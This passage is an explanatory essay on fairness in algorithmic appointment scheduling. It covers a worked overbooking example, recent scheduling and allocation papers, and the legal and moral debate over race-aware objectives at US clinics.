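*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) measures the trade-off in two ways. The *price of fairness* is the proportion of total benefit lost by choosing the fair plan over the efficient one. The *price of efficiency* is the proportion the worst-off person loses if the efficient plan is chosen instead. When these measures are applied to costs rather than benefits, exact equality in the example has a price of fairness of 88%. The price of efficiency is higher, because C, D and E wait more than twice as long under the cheapest schedule as under the equal one.

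The second row is a case of levelling down. C, D and E gain less than half a minute each, while A and B go from no wait to more than 8 minutes. Total waiting rises from 17.3 minutes to 31.6. The formula for protecting the worst-off group picks this same schedule, because it doesn't penalize A and B's waiting as long as the other group waits longer. The software makes A and B wait to reduce the doctor's overtime.

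A penalty on the gap has the same effect here. Any λ between about 1.3 and 21 leads to the second row, so a manager who raised λ from 2 to 20 would see no change. Exact equality requires a λ of more than 47.

Limiting the waits themselves works better in this example. The third and fourth rows have only slightly higher costs than the second, and neither makes any patient wait longer on average than the lowest-cost schedule does. The improvement requires the doctor to work more overtime. A receptionist who has to stay until the last patient leaves would also work longer, and the formula doesn't include that time.

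### Why fairness cost so little at the real clinic

Prediction is unusually valuable in this example, so the example exaggerates how much interfering with it raises the cost. Without predictions, the software would put the shared slot first and fill the places at random, for an average cost of 60.1, which is 39% more than the lowest-cost schedule. The loss at the real clinic was 14%. The increase from requiring exact equality also depends on the weights. If overtime counted 1.5 times as much as waiting instead of 4 times, that increase would be 50% instead of 88%.

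A more important difference is that the three Black patients in the example are also the three unreliable ones, so the software can't spare a Black patient a bad slot without giving it to a reliable patient. At a real clinic, each group includes both reliable and unreliable patients.

Suppose instead that B, D and E are Black, and A and C are not. The lowest-cost schedule is still A, B, D+E, C, with a cost of 43.2. Black patients now wait an average of 5.1 minutes per attended visit, and the others wait 4.3. The gap has fallen from 9.6 minutes to 0.8 with no increase in cost. The software could also swap C with D or E without changing the cost, since all three are equally likely to come. That would widen the gap to about 2 minutes, and a standard optimizer could return either schedule. A race-aware objective would break such ties in favour of the group that waits longer.

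A clinic with dozens of patients a day has many near-ties of this kind, which is probably the main reason the race-aware objective performed only 1% worse. The altered example doesn't prove this, because changing which patients are Black also brings the two groups' no-show rates closer together, to 30% and 25%. A proper test would run the objective on clinics with similar gaps in attendance but different amounts of overlap.

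Theory gives some support to the idea that fairness sacrifices less total benefit in large, varied problems. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) calculates the largest loss of total benefit that *max-min fairness*, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, can cause. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites a more encouraging result that, under certain conditions, a max-min fair allocation comes close to the highest possible total in large problems where people's benefits vary at random. Patients' waits are not random in this sense when one group faces most of the obstacles to attending, so a clinic with a sharp divide between its groups should expect a larger loss.

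Levelling down was probably mild at the real clinic, because the schedule lost little quality. If 30% of the patients who attend are Black, and they wait 13 minutes while others wait 10, equalizing the waits without changing the total would give everyone a wait of 10.9 minutes, which is 2.1 minutes shorter for Black patients and 0.9 minutes longer for the others.

### Recent methods and whom they protect

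*Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (Bauerhenne, Kolisch and Schulz, 2024) offers the closest recent alternative to a group-based objective. It sets a maximum wait for each individual patient that holds even on the worst possible day. The method needs to know how many patients will come and the shortest and longest time each visit could take, but it doesn't predict which patients will come, so a patient's attendance record can't lead to a worse slot.

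The method made waits more even than a weighted sum did in a test on data from the radiology department of a large university hospital. When the weighted sum also kept every wait acceptable, the guarantees generally led to lower costs from idle time and overtime, without lengthening the longest wait. These are worst-case costs, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages in the five-patient example.

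How much a guarantee helps depends on where the clinic sets the limit. Bauerhenne and colleagues cite research finding that most patients at an outpatient clinic would tolerate a 37-minute wait. Their formula doesn't count waiting time, so a wait below the limit doesn't worsen a schedule's score. With a 37-minute limit in the five-patient clinic, the software could move the shared slot to 9:00 to reduce overtime, and everyone booked after it might wait half an hour.

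Guarantees could also create a new disadvantaged group. When idle time has the same weight all day and every patient has the same guarantee, the best order under this method starts with the visits with the most predictable lengths. If visits with an interpreter vary more in length, patients who need one would tend to get later appointments.

*Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to decide whether to give each patient who asks for an appointment their own slot, a shared slot or no appointment. The software is trained to use slots well, to avoid both patients in a shared slot turning up, and to keep expected attendance close to one patient per slot. None of these aims protects a particular group. Researchers train several versions that weight the aims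 differently, and a clinic could then choose among them.

The second and third aims both favour pairing unreliable patients. Two patients who each come half the time add up to one expected patient, while two who each come 90% of the time add up to 1.8. The model doesn't include waiting times at the clinic, so a manager comparing the versions couldn't see who waits. The model can also reject requests, and if it rejected high-risk patients more often, they would get no appointment instead of a longer wait, which a study of waiting times would miss.

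Ambrosi and colleagues extend fairness to staff. Their program chooses dates for follow-up CT scans and divides the work of interpreting them among radiologists. It uses a *lexicographic min-max* rule, which makes the heaviest workload as light as possible, then the second heaviest, and so on. The later steps improve the distribution among the other radiologists, whereas an ordinary min-max rule minimizes only the heaviest workload.

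The program could make radiologists' workloads much more equal on data from an Italian emergency radiology department if it was allowed to move scans one or two days from the recommended date. This is worthwhile for most follow-up scans, but it still shifts a small burden from radiologists to patients. The program is designed to keep scans close to their target dates, but it doesn't compare social groups, so it could move some groups' scans more often than others'.

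In a children's hospital in Santiago, Chile, the groups at risk are medical specialties. Báez, Hoyos and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Operating Room Allocation Framework for Reducing Surgical Waiting Lists*, explain that the hospital had given each specialty a fairly fixed share of operating time, so some built up long waiting lists while others had more time than they needed. Their program aims to give each specialty a share that matches its demand:

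target hours for a specialty = total hours × (surgical hours its waiting list needs ÷ surgical hours all lists need)

In a 20-week simulation, the hospital operated on more patients and had shorter waits than under a more complex scheduling model. The formula helps children who are on a list, but a child whose family never got a referral isn't counted in the demand, so a specialty that poorer families struggle to reach could end up with too little operating time.

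None of these papers reports a trial in which a hospital scheduled appointments with the new method and compared patients' waits. Their tests used past records or simulations, as the original overbooking study did. The Chilean team developed its program with the hospital and built it around how staff assign operating rooms, which may make it easier to adopt than the others.

### Whether a clinic may use race

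The race-aware objective would protect white patients at a clinic where they waited longer. But it requires data on every patient's race, and two patients who differ only in race may get different slots. Many people object to that on principle, and it may also be illegal in the United States.

In 2022 Shanklin and colleagues thought the law might permit using race data in scheduling, because the rules on using race in lending and hiring did not extend to healthcare. The Food and Drug Administration had advised against using such data in "critical tasks" like diagnosis, but scheduling might not count as one. They acknowledged that courts had already considered attempts to compensate for a practice's unequal effects, and cited *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In that 2009 employment case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion test because of racial disparities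 in the scores.

Using race to assign slots looks much riskier legally in late 2026. A notice in the Federal Register quotes the Supreme Court's 2001 statement that Title VI "prohibits only intentional discrimination". Using race this way is intentional even if the purpose is to help. HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI rules in July, so a hospital can no longer easily argue that federal regulations require it to avoid unequal effects. The separate duty to reduce discrimination in decision tools doesn't support that argument either, because it doesn't cover ordinary scheduling.

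In September 2026, HHS announced that it had found violations of both Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions to Duke University's medical school. Section 1557 also applies to hospitals' appointments, so a clinic considering a race-aware objective would have to take the finding seriously, even though choosing students is very different from choosing appointment times and an agency's finding is not a court ruling.

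If a hospital's bed-assignment software counted as a clinical tool, the duty to look for discrimination in such tools would cover a race-aware version designed to remove a gap, because race is one of its inputs. The duty might not cover a version that used only past hospital stays and caused the gap.

The moral case for using race starts from the fact that the standard method already gives Black patients worse slots without referring to race. Shanklin and colleagues argue that ignoring race in such a system helps preserve its effects, and they urge clinics to overcome their "squeamishness" about race-aware methods. The burden on other patients is also small if the earlier estimate of about a minute each is right.

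One objection to a race-aware rule is that patients who wait longer because of it did nothing to cause the disparity and may be poor too. Another is that the rule would also benefit Black patients with good jobs and perfect attendance, who don't face the obstacles it is meant to offset. In a discussion of the study by Samorani and colleagues, co-author Shannon Harris expects some patients to question the need for a change and others to take offence that the bias occurred at all.

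Instead of using race, a clinic could protect whichever insurance group waits longest. This would reach many of the same people, and the longer waits of Medicaid patients are a problem in their own right. But Shanklin and colleagues note that US law has tended to treat using a stand-in for race as intentional discrimination, so a clinic that chose insurance because it tracks race might face the same complaint. Setting a maximum wait for everyone avoids this issue, and in the five-patient example the 15-minute limit also halved the gap between the groups.

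### Groups and burdens outside the formula

A group-based objective protects only the groups written into it. In Toronto, Taheri-Shirazi and colleagues found inequities linked to low income and language in children's imaging appointments, but none between girls and boys. Balancing waits by sex would not have fixed those inequities. Harris proposes checking several characteristics first, then balancing the one that shows a gap.

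That works less well when disadvantages combine. Suppose four equally large groups have these average waits:

| | Medicaid | Private insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| White patients | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

Black and white patients both wait 15 minutes on average, and so do the two insurance groups, but half of the patients wait twice as long as the rest. The clinic could protect each of the four combinations of race and insurance separately. But two racial groups, three types of insurance and two languages would make 12 combinations, with about three patients in each on a day with 40 appointments. Protecting the worst-off group would then be nearly the same as protecting the worst-off individual, as the race-unaware objective does, and that objective did less well on the clinic's data.

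The formula must also contain the right burden. Equal waits don't mean equal care if one group's visits are rushed because two patients came at once. On a ward, an objective that counts hours only from the bed request can't protect patients whose request came late. For shop rosters, a manager could add a charge for every shift that moves from one week to the next:

minimize: |staff scheduled − staff needed|, summed over the day + λ × hours moved since last week

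The Gap experiment suggests that a modest charge of this kind need not reduce sales. Seattle's law does something similar by making employers pay for late schedule changes, whatever the software's formula contains.

### More appointments instead of a better formula

Clinics overbook because they have too few appointments to waste, so one could argue they should add capacity instead of refining the software. In the five-patient clinic, another half hour of the doctor's time would give everyone their own slot, and nobody would wait. The doctor would be idle for 30 more minutes on average. If idle time and overtime each count twice as much as waiting, the weighted total is 60, which is less than the equal schedule's 81 and only slightly more than the 57.6 under the 15-minute limit.

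Research on public services gives some support to this view. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask how an agency can best find the people who most need help, such as jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. It can improve its predictions or check more people. They compare the two with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from checking more people ÷ gain from better predictions

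A ratio of 2 means that it is worth paying up to twice as much for a given increase in capacity as for a given improvement in prediction. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population, can check a fifth of the people, and has a model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. By the paper's formula, the agency finds about 44% of the worst-off group. Raising the explained variation to 45% would bring that to about 54%, while checking two fifths of the population would bring it to about 69%. The ratio is therefore a little over 2.

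Better prediction mattered more only when the model explained almost nothing or almost everything. The pattern also held in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. An earlier paper, *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), uses similar reasoning to work out when a model is good enough that it doesn't need improving.

These results apply well to reminder calls, where a clinic might do better to hire another caller than to buy a better model. They apply less well to overbooking, because Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that wrongly selecting someone does that person no harm. They also compare added capacity with better predictions, not with a different objective. At the specialty clinic, the race-aware objective removed the gap while lowering schedule quality by about 1%, and it would be hard to add many appointments with resources worth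 that much. More capacity would help patients of every group, but as long as a clinic books more patients than it has slots, its software still has to choose which patients share one.
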